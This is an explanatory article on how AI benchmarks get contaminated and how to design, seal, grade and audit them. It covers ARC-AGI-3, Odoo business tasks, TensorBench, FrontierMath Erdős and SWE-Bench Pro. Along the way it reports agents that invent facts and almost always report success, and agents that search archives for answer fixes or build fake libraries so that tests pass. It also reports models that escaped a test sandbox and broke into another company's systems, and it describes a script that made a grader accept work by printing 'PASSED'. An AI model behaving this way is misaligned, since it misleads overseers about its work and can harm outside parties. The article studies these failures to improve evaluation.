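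Keeping the test games private doesn't stop developers from preparing for the format, as ARC Prize's own competition shows. Its entries are built for this benchmark and run on the fully private games. The research group Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, according to Faisal, and the runner-up was 1.40 points behind, according to its press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. Both teams scored above 70% on games they had never seen by preparing for the format. A commercial model's high score on unseen games could have the same cause.

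Practice on the older, static puzzles does not seem to be enough to do well on ARC-AGI-3. In ARC Prize's results list, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored nearly the same on ARC-AGI-2 (83.9% and 81.7%), but 72.44% and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. The gap could come from training on games, broader training in long tasks, or partly from the harness, if the two models used different ones.

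Astra's efficiency also fits both explanations. In the Adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people, even in games the models solved. A model could need few actions because it learns quickly, or because it has already played thousands of similar games and starts with the kinds of actions that worked in them.

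The results are good evidence that leading models can work out the rules of new games in this format, but weaker evidence of how they handle environments that differ more. ARC Prize notes that its games are deterministic and have fixed goals, and it does not claim that Astra is an AGI.

### A company's business software

Unlike games, workplace software rarely indicates when a task is complete. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) tested a coding agent in Odoo, a widely used enterprise resource planning system for managing a company's orders, stock, purchasing and staff.

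The researchers filled Odoo with the records of an invented company and gave the agent a shell, a database login and brief examples of five record types. They withheld fuller documentation, so the agent had to explore the system by writing scripts. In one scenario, two customers want 40 and 30 chairs by different deadlines and within separate budgets. The agent has to divide the stock, order parts and schedule production while keeping a profit margin of at least 25% and buying as cheaply as possible.

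A program then compared the final database with the correct outcome. It checked whether the agent had met the constraints, found the best plan, linked related records and followed company policy.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above 80% on the first 10 scenarios, which were easy. Ivanov and colleagues then tested Claude and GPT-5 on 20 scenarios of increasing difficulty. As the number of decisions and constraints grew, the agents first produced workable but unnecessarily expensive plans, and later broke the constraints. GPT-5's plans were at least as good as Claude's, but it made more errors in its calls to Odoo and scored lower overall.

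Ivanov and colleagues describe four types of failure besides poor planning:

- **Crude shortcuts in code.** When the policy allowed only American vendors, the agent selected those with words such as "American" or "Northern" in their names. The vendor records had a country field.
- **Invented facts.** The agent had to scrap circuit boards damaged by condensation. It assumed they were in a fridge, searched for a location by that name, found nothing and concluded that someone had already thrown them away.
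- **Ignored rules.** The agent split an employee's vacation although the policy required consecutive days.
- **Overconfidence.** The agent almost always reported success, whatever the outcome.

They attribute the overconfidence to uneven feedback. Odoo rejects a misspelled field name immediately but accepts an order from the wrong vendor without a warning. They also suggest that training on code teaches models to treat a script that runs as a finished task. The examples fit this explanation, but the study didn't test it, as it could have by adding warnings about broken business rules.

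It is also unclear how much unfamiliarity contributed to the failures. Odoo's Community Edition is open source and has been popular for years, so both models had probably seen its code in training. That may be why Claude made correct calls with so little documentation. The company's records and policies were new, but the prompt stated the policies. The hardest scenarios were also difficult puzzles in their own right, and the researchers acknowledge that people would struggle with many of them without a computer. Both models are now more than a year old, so the failure types are more useful than the scores.

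### New features in a small compiler

*TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026) tested agents on Scorch, a much less familiar program with about 11,000 lines of Python. Scorch extends PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, to support sparse tensors, which are arrays that save space by storing only their nonzero values. It translates each operation through two intermediate forms into C++ code, so a small new feature may require changes at several stages.

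Of the 199 tasks, 194 involve adding new features and five involve restructuring. One task is to write a function that multiplies every entry of one sparse list by every entry of another. The agent also has to write tests for the feature. It passes if its tests and all of Scorch's existing ones succeed. The existing tests mostly run operations on random data and compare the results with a reference, usually PyTorch.

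Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code passed 64.8% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 in Codex passed 58.8%. Their predecessors, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, passed 42.7% and 38.7%. Qwen3-Coder came last with 22.1%.

A pass shows that the agent didn't break anything the existing tests cover, but the agent's own tests are the main check on the new feature. If the agent misunderstood the request, its code and its tests could contain the same mistake. Yan and Kjolstad audited the solutions for tricks such as empty tests, but the audit did not cover whether the features worked. The pass rates are therefore not comparable with those on SWE-bench, where the agent never sees the tests used to grade its work.

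Scorch is unfamiliar only in some respects. Its code is public, and its interface is close enough to PyTorch's that a program can swap one for the other. The models are very familiar with PyTorch, and they routinely add features to Python projects. Scorch's internal design is probably the least familiar part, though Yan and Kjolstad did not measure the models' familiarity with it. Memorized fixes are less of a concern than on SWE-bench, because any working solution can pass and the tasks don't depend on a published reference fix.

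Yan and Kjolstad conclude that the agents are better at local additions than at changes to the compiler's overall structure, because the 31 tasks that both leading agents failed include many of the second kind. Two other results make this less certain. Opus 4.7 did best on new storage formats (95.0%) and on scheduling (73.0%), which often require coordinated changes across the compiler. And the two agents' failures hardly overlap more than chance would predict. Opus 4.7 failed 70 tasks and GPT-5.5 failed 82, so if their failures were unrelated, they would share:

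70 × 82 / 199 = 28.8 tasks

The actual number was 31. If the unfamiliar design made certain tasks hard for every agent, the overlap should be larger. Differences between the agents' own tests, or chance variation between runs, may explain many of the failures.

### Feedback, memory and cheap experiments

All these agents had to learn about their surroundings by acting, but they had different means of doing so:

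| | Feedback on mistakes | Cost of an experiment |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | A new screen after every action, and a new level after success | Each action can lower the score |
| Odoo | Error messages for invalid code, almost nothing for broken business rules | Looking up a record is nearly free |
| TensorBench | Extensive tests of existing features, only the agent's own for new ones | Running the tests takes time |

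The evidence is strongest for memory, because the ARC-AGI-3 comparisons change the harness while keeping the model and the games the same. An agent can also preserve what it has learned without relying on a summary. Faisal reports that Fox and co-authors won the competition's prize for research papers with a system that keeps a complete record of the game and lets the model search it with code.

When actions in an unfamiliar environment carry a penalty, an agent can write a program that models the environment and experiment on that instead. In a separate test with a code interpreter, ARC Prize saw Astra write small programs for each game, including a maze solver, a model of the patrols in tu93 and a script that compared its predictions with the actual screen. This approach resembles the Python generators that agents built for Brainfuck.

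*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, presents a harness called Schema that is based on this method. The model writes the game's rules as a program, checks the program against all earlier moves and uses it to plan its next ones. Zeng and colleagues report a score of about 99% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, although Opus 4.8 had scored only 1.5% in ARC Prize's official test. The two scores are not comparable, because Zeng and colleagues used the easier public games, used the stronger model to rerun games that scored below 80, and kept the better result. ARC Prize has not verified the 99% score. Even so, the gap suggests that much of the early difficulty lay in keeping track of evidence and testing ideas against it.

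The Odoo agent could also experiment easily, but it didn't always run the right query, such as one that would have shown each vendor's country. When its search for the fridge returned nothing, it should have doubted its assumption, but it took the result as proof that the boards were gone. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent with a wrong theory soon sees a screen it didn't predict. An agent in a business system has to create such tests itself, for example by searching every location for the damaged boards before deciding where they are.

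## Research, open problems and other creative work

Odoo and Scorch were partly unfamiliar to the agents, but people had already decided what the agents should produce. Creative work leaves more of that decision open. A task is creative if its result has to be new and good. What counts as good depends on the field. A theorem should be true and interesting, for example, while a program should work, be useful and be easy for others to change.

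Hidden tests measure only part of the second requirement. They check whether a program behaves correctly in the cases they cover, but not whether its design is sensible or whether it was worth writing. They don't measure newness, since a copied solution passes as easily as an original one.

Even a perfect check of correctness does not measure how important a result is. *About FrontierMath* explains that Epoch AI asks mathematicians how significant each problem is in its collections of unsolved mathematics problems. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* observes that most discoveries made with AI so far have come from areas where checking is relatively fast. This pattern may partly reflect which results people can confirm quickly, rather than where agents are most creative.

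In an early attempt to measure creativity in code, Lu and colleagues (2024) waited for a model to solve a problem, then banned a technique it had used, such as a loop, and asked for another solution. Sharma and colleagues similarly banned generators in Brainfuck, but they did so to find out why the agents scored so highly. A ban forces an agent to do something different, but the new solution may only be a clumsier way to reach a known answer.

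### Scale, method and goal

Work can be new in several ways, and some of them demand much less creativity than others:

- **Novelty of scale:** the project is unusually large, but people know how to do each part.
- **Novelty of method:** the goal is clear, but nobody knows how to reach it.
- **Novelty of goal:** the agent also has to decide what is worth finding or making.

In May 2026, the blogger thezvi's *AI #169* listed the rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, among recent uses of language models. The project was new mainly in scale. It moved all of Bun to the Rust programming language in nine days and produced over a million lines of code.

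A complete, working version of Bun already existed in Zig, and it could be checked whenever it was unclear what the new code should do. Some decisions about method remained, because Rust enforces rules about memory that Zig does not. The task was to port the original, so the agent's exposure to it should not count as contamination. A successful port is good evidence that agents can carry out very large projects when they have a detailed example to follow, but much weaker evidence that they could have designed Bun.

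Mathematics has a similar example. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous problem about points in the plane, with an 18-page proof. Writing the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, later took 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Most of those lines derived an established result that Lean's library lacked. The formal version is about as long as the new Bun, but the 18-page proof already contained the new mathematics.

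### Sixty-eight unsolved problems

FrontierMath Erdős tests for novel methods. Its problems come from a website that collects questions posed or popularized by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom, who runs the site, chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open in August 2026 (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*). He included a conjecture only if a person's solution to it would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

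An agent must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. It has no network connection, but it can use mathematical software and an offline collection of 476,000 papers dated up to 2022. It gets one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours of working time. A separate program then checks that the proof is valid and that the agent has not altered the conjecture.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

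Astra had an accidental advantage because OpenAI had not yet published its price, so the harness calculated its costs at GPT-5.6 Sol's lower rate. The attempts that reached the limit actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by counting only solutions that cost at most $300 at the true price, which excluded a disproof of problem 1 that cost $405.

They also ran Astra many more times, with varying setups and larger budgets. Across all attempts, it solved five problems at least once:

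| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | Distinct arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 1 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 3 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 3 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 | – |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 | – |

These repeats make Astra's lead more convincing, because a difference of two problems in 68 could easily be luck. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten of its attempts, each time for less than $300. The other four models failed all eight of their attempts at the same two problems.

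The full set of attempts cost over $220,000, of which the 14 successful ones account for about $4,600, or 2%. If Epoch AI had published only the successful attempts, each solution would have appeared to cost about $330. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate from the main benchmark run that each solution cost roughly $10,000, including the failures. They cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that people announce AI's successes in mathematics but not its failures.

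The results probably understate Astra's mathematical ability, because an agent can find a correct argument and still run out of money while translating it into Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the benchmark tests only whether a model can solve problems, and in much of mathematics finding the right question is harder.

### What an unsolved problem rules out

No complete proof of any of these conjectures existed in August 2026, so a model trained before then could not have memorized one. It could still have learned partial results, techniques from neighboring fields, or a theorem that nobody had thought to apply to them.

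Problem 1 is a good example. It asks how small the numbers in a set can be if every selection from the set has a different sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property. So do 3, 5, 6 and 7, and their largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that in a set of *n* numbers, the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*:

largest number in {1, 2, 4, 8} = 8 = 0.50 × 2^4

largest number in {3, 5, 6, 7} = 7 ≈ 0.44 × 2^4

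best construction published before Astra's: largest number ≈ 0.22 × 2^*n*

**Astra's result: no fixed fraction works, because suitable large sets go below any fraction above zero**

Reproducing the published construction would not have solved the problem, because 0.22 is still a fixed fraction. But a model could have learned useful techniques from it. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas, and that even a famous problem may need only a small change to a known method. Such a solution can be legitimate research, but specialists need time to work out how much of it is new.

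Bloom chose the problems partly to make trivial solutions less likely. He had previously criticized using his website as a benchmark, because many of the problems AI had solved were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to familiar techniques. Mathematicians have paid a great deal of attention to most of the 68, so an easy solution would be more surprising. Experts have not yet studied the proofs thoroughly, and Bloom calls his own explanations of them placeholders.

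The offline papers may not have helped much, since adding the same collection made no difference to accuracy in an earlier benchmark of open conjectures. But published work may still have mattered, because a model may already have learned the relevant results in training.

Song's test is based on the assumption that similar answers from separate sessions come from memory. The repeated solutions are also evidence against that assumption. Astra's two disproofs of problem 1 use essentially the same argument, even though no disproof had been published for it to remember. But Song compares wording rather than mathematical ideas, so the two cases are not exactly alike.

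The protection against memorized proofs is also temporary. Epoch AI's web page for the benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by October 29. Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. Epoch AI proposes leaving out any problem solved before a model's training cutoff and comparing models on the rest.

This removes the published answers but not the methods in them. Seven of the original problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. Adamczewski and Bloom consider it possible, though surprising, that one new insight could settle all seven. If someone publishes such an insight while solving one, a later model could apply it to the others and score higher partly because of what it had read.

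### Research questions without a published answer

The Erdős problems state exactly what the agent has to prove. Most research starts from a broader question, and the researcher has to decide which experiments could answer it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can do this, using questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. The agents could therefore use the web without finding the papers' results. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for a conference.

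The "Personas" question was about the characters that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The "TabPFN" question was about how to detect when new data differ from the data that a model for tables has been given. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own use and extra computing power for experiments.

The agents handled nearly all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People had to fix one bug in the harness, and they also extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft. The original authors found the literature reviews impressive and the opening ideas similar to their own, but they rejected both papers:

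| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |

The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, objected mainly that the TabPFN paper's conclusion did not follow from its evidence. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, mostly using artificial changes to the data, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no internal signal would. Keeping the original authors' answer secret had prevented the agent from copying it, but Nguyen still found no original positive contribution and thought the work too close to earlier papers.

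David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, objected that the agent had apparently handpicked the personality traits it studied, used a small dataset without much justification, and chosen a measure that might be circular. He thought the agent had chosen its methods after seeing the results. Both reviewers also found the writing very hard to follow.

The records of the agents' work help explain these weaknesses. The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent gave up on six approaches within 14 hours and never tried a fundamentally different one, though it had about 110 hours left. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

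Another copy of the model repeatedly reviewed the agents' drafts, never recommended acceptance, and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding qualifications. Kirgis and colleagues attribute this to poor judgment and a lack of creative problem-solving, although some of their coauthors think the agents got stuck on their first approach. The instructions may also have contributed, because they required a paper and gave the agents no option to report failure.

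Two rejections say very little about how often agents would succeed. Before the experiment, twelve of the coauthors had estimated the chance of at least a weak acceptance, and their median answer was 30%. If that were the true chance for each paper, both would fail about half the time:

chance of two rejections = (1 − 0.30)² = 0.49

Even an agent with a true success rate of 77% would get two rejections about 5% of the time, so the scores can't distinguish an agent that almost never succeeds from one that succeeds fairly often. The reviewers' detailed objections and the agents' records are more informative because they show what went wrong. A rerun of the TabPFN question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex had many of the same problems, though it used real data and spent its $3,000 in just over two days. Because the rerun repeated the same question, it is weak evidence about other kinds of research.

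The grading also has limits, because the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, which could have affected the design. They also didn't compare the AI with researchers who were new to the question and had the same six days. The original authors had spent months on their papers, so a capable newcomer might have failed as well.

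### Who discovered the enzymes

An agent that finds an interesting pattern on its own comes closer to setting a new goal, but its success is harder to credit if someone had already found the pattern. On September 23, 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced a discovery Claude made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defense system that became the basis of a widely used gene-editing tool. Researchers first noticed it as an unusual repeating pattern in DNA.

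Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a huge genetic database for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* describes how about 950 agents worked for 21 hours, collected more than 200,000 possible enzymes and narrowed them to about 20. One agent noticed regularly repeating DNA beside the gene for one of these enzymes, in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic named the system ART.

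Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had already found it. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he said the team had been sharing its research with Claude. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Mestre first identified the enzymes in 2022, and his group found the associated RNA molecules more than a year before the announcement. He had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes, and worried that Anthropic had used them to train later models.

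Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team had no access to those conversations. Mestre acknowledges in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that he cannot show that Anthropic deliberately took his work. He thinks it more likely that the search involved much more existing knowledge and human guidance than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

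Anthropic's best evidence against prior exposure is the record of the search. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report that Claude found the enzyme family by reading the DNA directly and recognizing the unusual repeats. They also identified signals inside the model, Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA, which supports their account of how Claude noticed the pattern. This evidence doesn't rule out prior exposure, because a model that had learned from a draft that these enzymes were interesting could examine the same DNA and write a similar report.

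The two groups could also have reached the same result independently, without any leak, as happens regularly in science. Both had access to the public genetic sequences, and earlier research had already described the gene. Mestre says his group identified the RNA molecules from the same 2022 experiment that Anthropic used.

Anthropic could search its training data for passages from Mestre's drafts. It could also ask the same model, without access to the database, what lies beside this gene. A correct and specific answer would suggest exposure, though a failure to answer wouldn't rule it out. Repeating the database search with a model trained before Mestre's uploads would give a result that is harder to interpret, because he had used Claude for three years and a model that old would also be much less capable. The same obstacle arises with *p0* on coding benchmarks.

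Even if Claude never saw the drafts, its independence was limited, because Anthropic's scientists chose the enzyme family and the database, then analyzed and tested the result. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, notes that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London still sees a real change, because Claude received a broad instruction and had to judge for itself what was interesting. Both observations seem right, since people set the general goal and Claude chose which pattern to pursue.

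The value of the result is also uncertain. Anthropic's scientists confirmed that the repeats produce small RNAs when placed in *E. coli*. They have not shown what those RNAs do, or that the supposed enzyme copies RNA into DNA. ART is a promising lead so far, but it may have no use in gene editing.

A later claim raised similar questions about credit, though it didn't involve anyone's private drafts. Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers used Claude to search 15 billion proteins for relatives of the protein that forms vaults, hollow particles of unknown purpose in animal and plant cells. They found candidates in bacteria and in viruses that infect bacteria. The team purified protein from fifteen of the candidates, and seven of those formed vault-like particles.

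Edward Marcotte, a biochemist at the University of Texas, was not surprised by the search results, because earlier studies had pointed to such proteins in bacteria and viruses. He thought the real advance was the laboratory evidence that the particles form. Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and had joined the project as an adviser a month earlier, found it hard to say how much of the credit belonged to Claude and how much to Anthropic's money.

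## How to build and report a test that limits prior exposure

Anthropic did not design its enzyme search as a test, so questions about what Claude had already seen came up only after the announcement. A benchmark designer can address many of these questions in advance by choosing tasks carefully, sealing the environment, checking the grading and reviewing what the agents did.

No single precaution is enough. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, sort exposure into five types according to the remedies it survives:

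- **Direct:** the model trained on the test item itself.
- **Derivative:** it trained on the material from which someone wrote the item.
- **Temporal:** it trained on later events that reveal the answer.
- **Distributional:** it trained on so many similar items that it can follow a pattern.
- **Acquired:** it finds the answer during the test, which is runtime contamination.

Some researchers argue that keeping a test private prevents only direct exposure. SWE-Bench Pro's held-out tasks, for example, are secret, but they come from public repositories, so a model may have trained on the fixes. Its tasks from startups' private code avoid this problem.

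### Choosing the tasks

The choice of tasks determines how much training contamination is possible. Each of the main options has a different cost and lasts for a different length of time:

| Tasks | Cost | Realism | How long they last | Exposure that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | High, since experts write each task or a company shares its code | High, if the requests resemble real work | Until the tasks or solutions leak | Practice on similar tasks, and knowledge of any public code involved |
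| Fresh | Low per task, but collection never ends | High, since the bugs are real | Months, until new models train on the fixes | Practice, knowledge of the library, and published fixes if the network is open |
| Disguised | Moderate, since software makes the changes and people check them | Lower, since the names can be misleading | Until models see through the disguise or train on the altered copies | Bugs that the model still recognizes |
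| Unsolved | Low to collect, but expensive to run and verify | High for research, low for everyday programming | Until someone publishes a solution | Partial results and related methods |

Writing original tasks takes a lot of work. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), engineers proposed changes to projects they knew well and wrote a solution and a grader for each task. They could not use a bug that anyone had already fixed in public. Thirty-nine engineers contributed, and 100 tasks from 17 of them made the final set. Toptal, the company behind the benchmark, published 24 tasks and kept 76 private.

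The researchers checked that every grader gave the engineer's solution full marks and the unchanged repository zero. They also confirmed that the grader accepted a different valid solution for 35 tasks and rejected a deliberate cheat for 30. A search of about 500,000 records from 93 public datasets found no duplicates.

This makes memorized solutions very unlikely. But almost all the tasks use public repositories, so the models probably know much of the surrounding code. Vrdoljak and colleagues acknowledge that they test problem solving in familiar-looking code.

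### The price of freshness

Fresh tasks are scarce, and a small set gives an imprecise score. If *p* is the pass rate and *n* the number of tasks, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

**margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)**

For a pass rate of 65%:

50 tasks: 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 50) = 0.132, or about 13 points

500 tasks: 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 500) = 0.042, or about 4 points

Getting the margin down to 2 points would take almost 2,200 tasks. A project that finds 50 good tasks a month would need ten months to collect 500, and by then new models may have trained on the oldest fixes.

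Testers can get more information from a small set of tasks by giving partial credit and running each task several times. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% on the 100 tasks in ExpertCrowd-SWE, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. A single pass-or-fail attempt at each task would have had a margin of about 9 points. The 67.3% is an average of partial scores, and only 26.6% of the model's runs earned full credit.

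Comparing two models on the same tasks also helps, because an unusually easy or hard selection affects both. Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 3.6 points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 9.7, so the test did not show which model was better.

Rerunning agents on the same tasks doesn't reveal the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, the margins of error from rerunning the agents were 0.4 to 1.9 points, compared with 3.3 to 5.5 from the choice of tasks. A leaderboard that reports only the variation between runs will make its ranking look too certain.

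### Keeping answers out of training data

Benchmark designers often add a canary string, which is a long random code, to their files. Developers preparing training data can then search for the code and discard any document that contains it. If a model can recite the code, it must have trained on at least one such document.

The blog post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* traces canary strings to BIG-bench, a collection of language tests from 2022. It reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can both reproduce the BIG-bench string. This doesn't prove that the models were trained on the answers, because the string also appears in articles about benchmarks.

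According to the post, Google chooses not to filter by marker strings and uses weaker methods instead. A commenter who claims direct knowledge of Gemini disagrees, saying that Google's filter removes text containing benchmark questions whether or not the string is present. Using both methods makes sense, as the commenter also suggests, because they catch different documents. But neither does much about a fix already in a popular library, where the corrected code contains no marker and may not mention the issue.

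OpenAI also recommends password protection for published datasets. Encrypting the answers keeps them out of ordinary web crawls, but anyone with the password can post a readable copy. Like marker strings, encryption works best when the solutions have never been public in another form.

Developers can also exclude tasks that show signs of memorization, as Anthropic did when it checked Claude Opus 4.7's lead over its predecessor. This limits the effect of past exposure, but screening may miss some tasks, and the ones it removes may be easier than the rest. If two companies exclude different tasks, their models' scores effectively come from different tests. A useful report would list the excluded tasks and give every model's score with and without them.

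### Sealing the environment

None of these measures prevents an agent from finding a published fix during the test, so testers also have to remove the repository's later history and control the agent's network access.

Cursor's sealed environment still allows downloads from approved package registries. Jain calls this a best-effort control. The registries may be a weak point because a later release of the project may contain the fix. Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026) report in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that after their company, Poolside, blocked GitHub, agents looked for solutions in web archives and package registries.

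*SWE-Bench Pro V2* describes a stricter setup in which the agent can contact only the server that runs the model. The testers also turn off web search tools that run outside the container. Some tasks have tests that need to download software, so the testers restore network access for grading, after the agent has finished.

Allowing only one address is safer than blocking a list of known websites, because nobody can list every place where a fix might appear. ExpertCrowd-SWE avoids most downloads by storing the required software in the container in advance.

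Sealing the test environment doesn't remove contamination from training, and a capable agent may still break out. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an evaluation of hacking skills and broke into another company's systems. Angulo and colleagues note that accounts differ on whether this breach gave the models an answer key. They also caution that this was a single event, with safety settings deliberately relaxed, so it doesn't show how often such escapes happen.

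### Tools that engineers really use

Sealing the test off from the web has a drawback, since engineers search the web all the time. Adams and colleagues argue that blocking web search makes the test less like the product customers use. They also point out that adapting the solution to a similar problem is an important engineering skill, and that it can be hard to distinguish from cheating.

Cursor replies that testers should first decide which behavior they want to measure, then build the environment around it and disclose the setup. Jain argues that open access changes what the score means for old public bugs. In private repositories, agents can keep their normal tools because there is no published fix to find.

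The reply is convincing about what a score means, but private repositories make results harder for outsiders to check. On a public benchmark, testers could run every agent in an open and a sealed environment and publish both scores. Including documentation in the sealed environment would make the gap between the scores depend less on access to ordinary reference material. The sealed score would be the better guide to how agents handle unsolved bugs, and the open score would be the better guide to work where they are welcome to use existing fixes.

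### Running and grading

Some testers tell agents not to look up solutions. In early tests at Poolside, this instruction reduced lookups but did not eliminate them. Angulo and colleagues do not count instructions as a control, because the result would then depend on whether the agent obeys. Testers can still use instructions to make clear which behavior they will penalize.

The treatment of unfinished runs can affect a close ranking. Vrdoljak and colleagues discarded and repeated runs that reached the limit on steps or output, including 27 by Claude Opus 5.5. If those runs had counted as zeros alongside its 500 scored runs, its score would have been about:

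67.3 × 500 / 527 = 63.9%

That would erase almost all of its lead over GPT-6 Astra, which scored 63.7%. The calculation is a worst case, since an unfinished run may still earn partial credit. SWE-Bench Pro V2 instead stops each agent just before 50 minutes and grades whatever it has produced.

They also grade the work in a clean copy of the environment. Previously, the tests ran in the container the agent had just used, so the agent could affect the result without solving the task. To demonstrate the problem, they wrote a script that changed no source code but replaced the Python program with one that printed "PASSED", and the old grader accepted it.

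When some real agents couldn't download a library, they built a fake version outside the project's files, and their solutions passed the tests in the original container. The new procedure saves only the agent's changes to the project (its patch), applies them to a fresh copy and runs the tests there. Those solutions failed without the fake libraries. An agent could still include a fake library in its patch, so the testers search patches for signs of this.

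### Auditing the runs

A sudden jump in a score can be a reason to read the transcripts. Poolside became suspicious when one of its models gained 20% on SWE-Bench Pro over a weekend, reaching about 64%, without similar gains on other benchmarks. The model had been finding fixes in the repository's history.

Another model can read far more transcripts than people can, as in Cursor's audit. But Adams and colleagues warn that model judges catch only known kinds of shortcut, so people also need to keep reviewing samples. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) suggests planting random values where an agent has no legitimate reason to look. If one appears in an agent's work, the agent has probably read something it shouldn't have. The paper also raises the possibility of having agents try to cheat before the real test, to expose weaknesses in the environment.

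Audits detect runtime contamination only after it has happened. They reveal little about training contamination, because a model can reproduce a fix it memorized in training without leaving a suspicious search in the transcript.

### SWE-Bench Pro: from recommendation to repair

Testers also need to audit the tasks. SWE-Bench Pro went from recommended benchmark to failed audit in five months.

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers report results on SWE-Bench Pro instead of SWE-bench Verified, in which it had found contamination and faulty tests. In OpenAI's probes, no model reproduced a complete SWE-Bench Pro fix word for word. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* also describes developers moving to the newer benchmark for a clearer signal.

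The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's July audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Better models probably explain only part of the rise. GPT-5 scored 23.3% at the benchmark's launch, but the leaderboard that Deng and colleagues maintain later listed it at 41.8%. According to the leaderboard, some results come from runs with a cost cap and a 50-turn limit, and the rest from runs with no cost cap and up to 250 turns. Looser limits may therefore account for up to 18.5 points of the 57-point rise. Published fixes could also have contributed, since sealing the environment lowered some models' scores by 14 points or more.

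For the July audit, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. Investigator agents examined each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, labeling 200 as broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

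Most of the defects made tasks unfair. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, and some instructions were misleading. The agent-assisted review found that 4.1% of the benchmark had the opposite problem, with tests that let incomplete solutions pass. That leaves about 23% with defects that could block a correct solution. If all of those tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored above 77%. The best model scored 80.3%, which suggests that it passed some of them, either by guessing the missing details or through prior exposure.

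The estimate may be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter passed. It may instead be too high if reviewers were more likely to find fault with a task because they knew it had been flagged.

### How engineers repaired the tasks

In October, researchers at Scale AI and Reflection AI released version 2, which repaired 391 tasks and removed 89, together 66% of the original set. This doesn't mean that two-thirds of the tasks were unfair, because for 223 of these 480, the only task-specific change was to the grading files, such as running fewer irrelevant tests.

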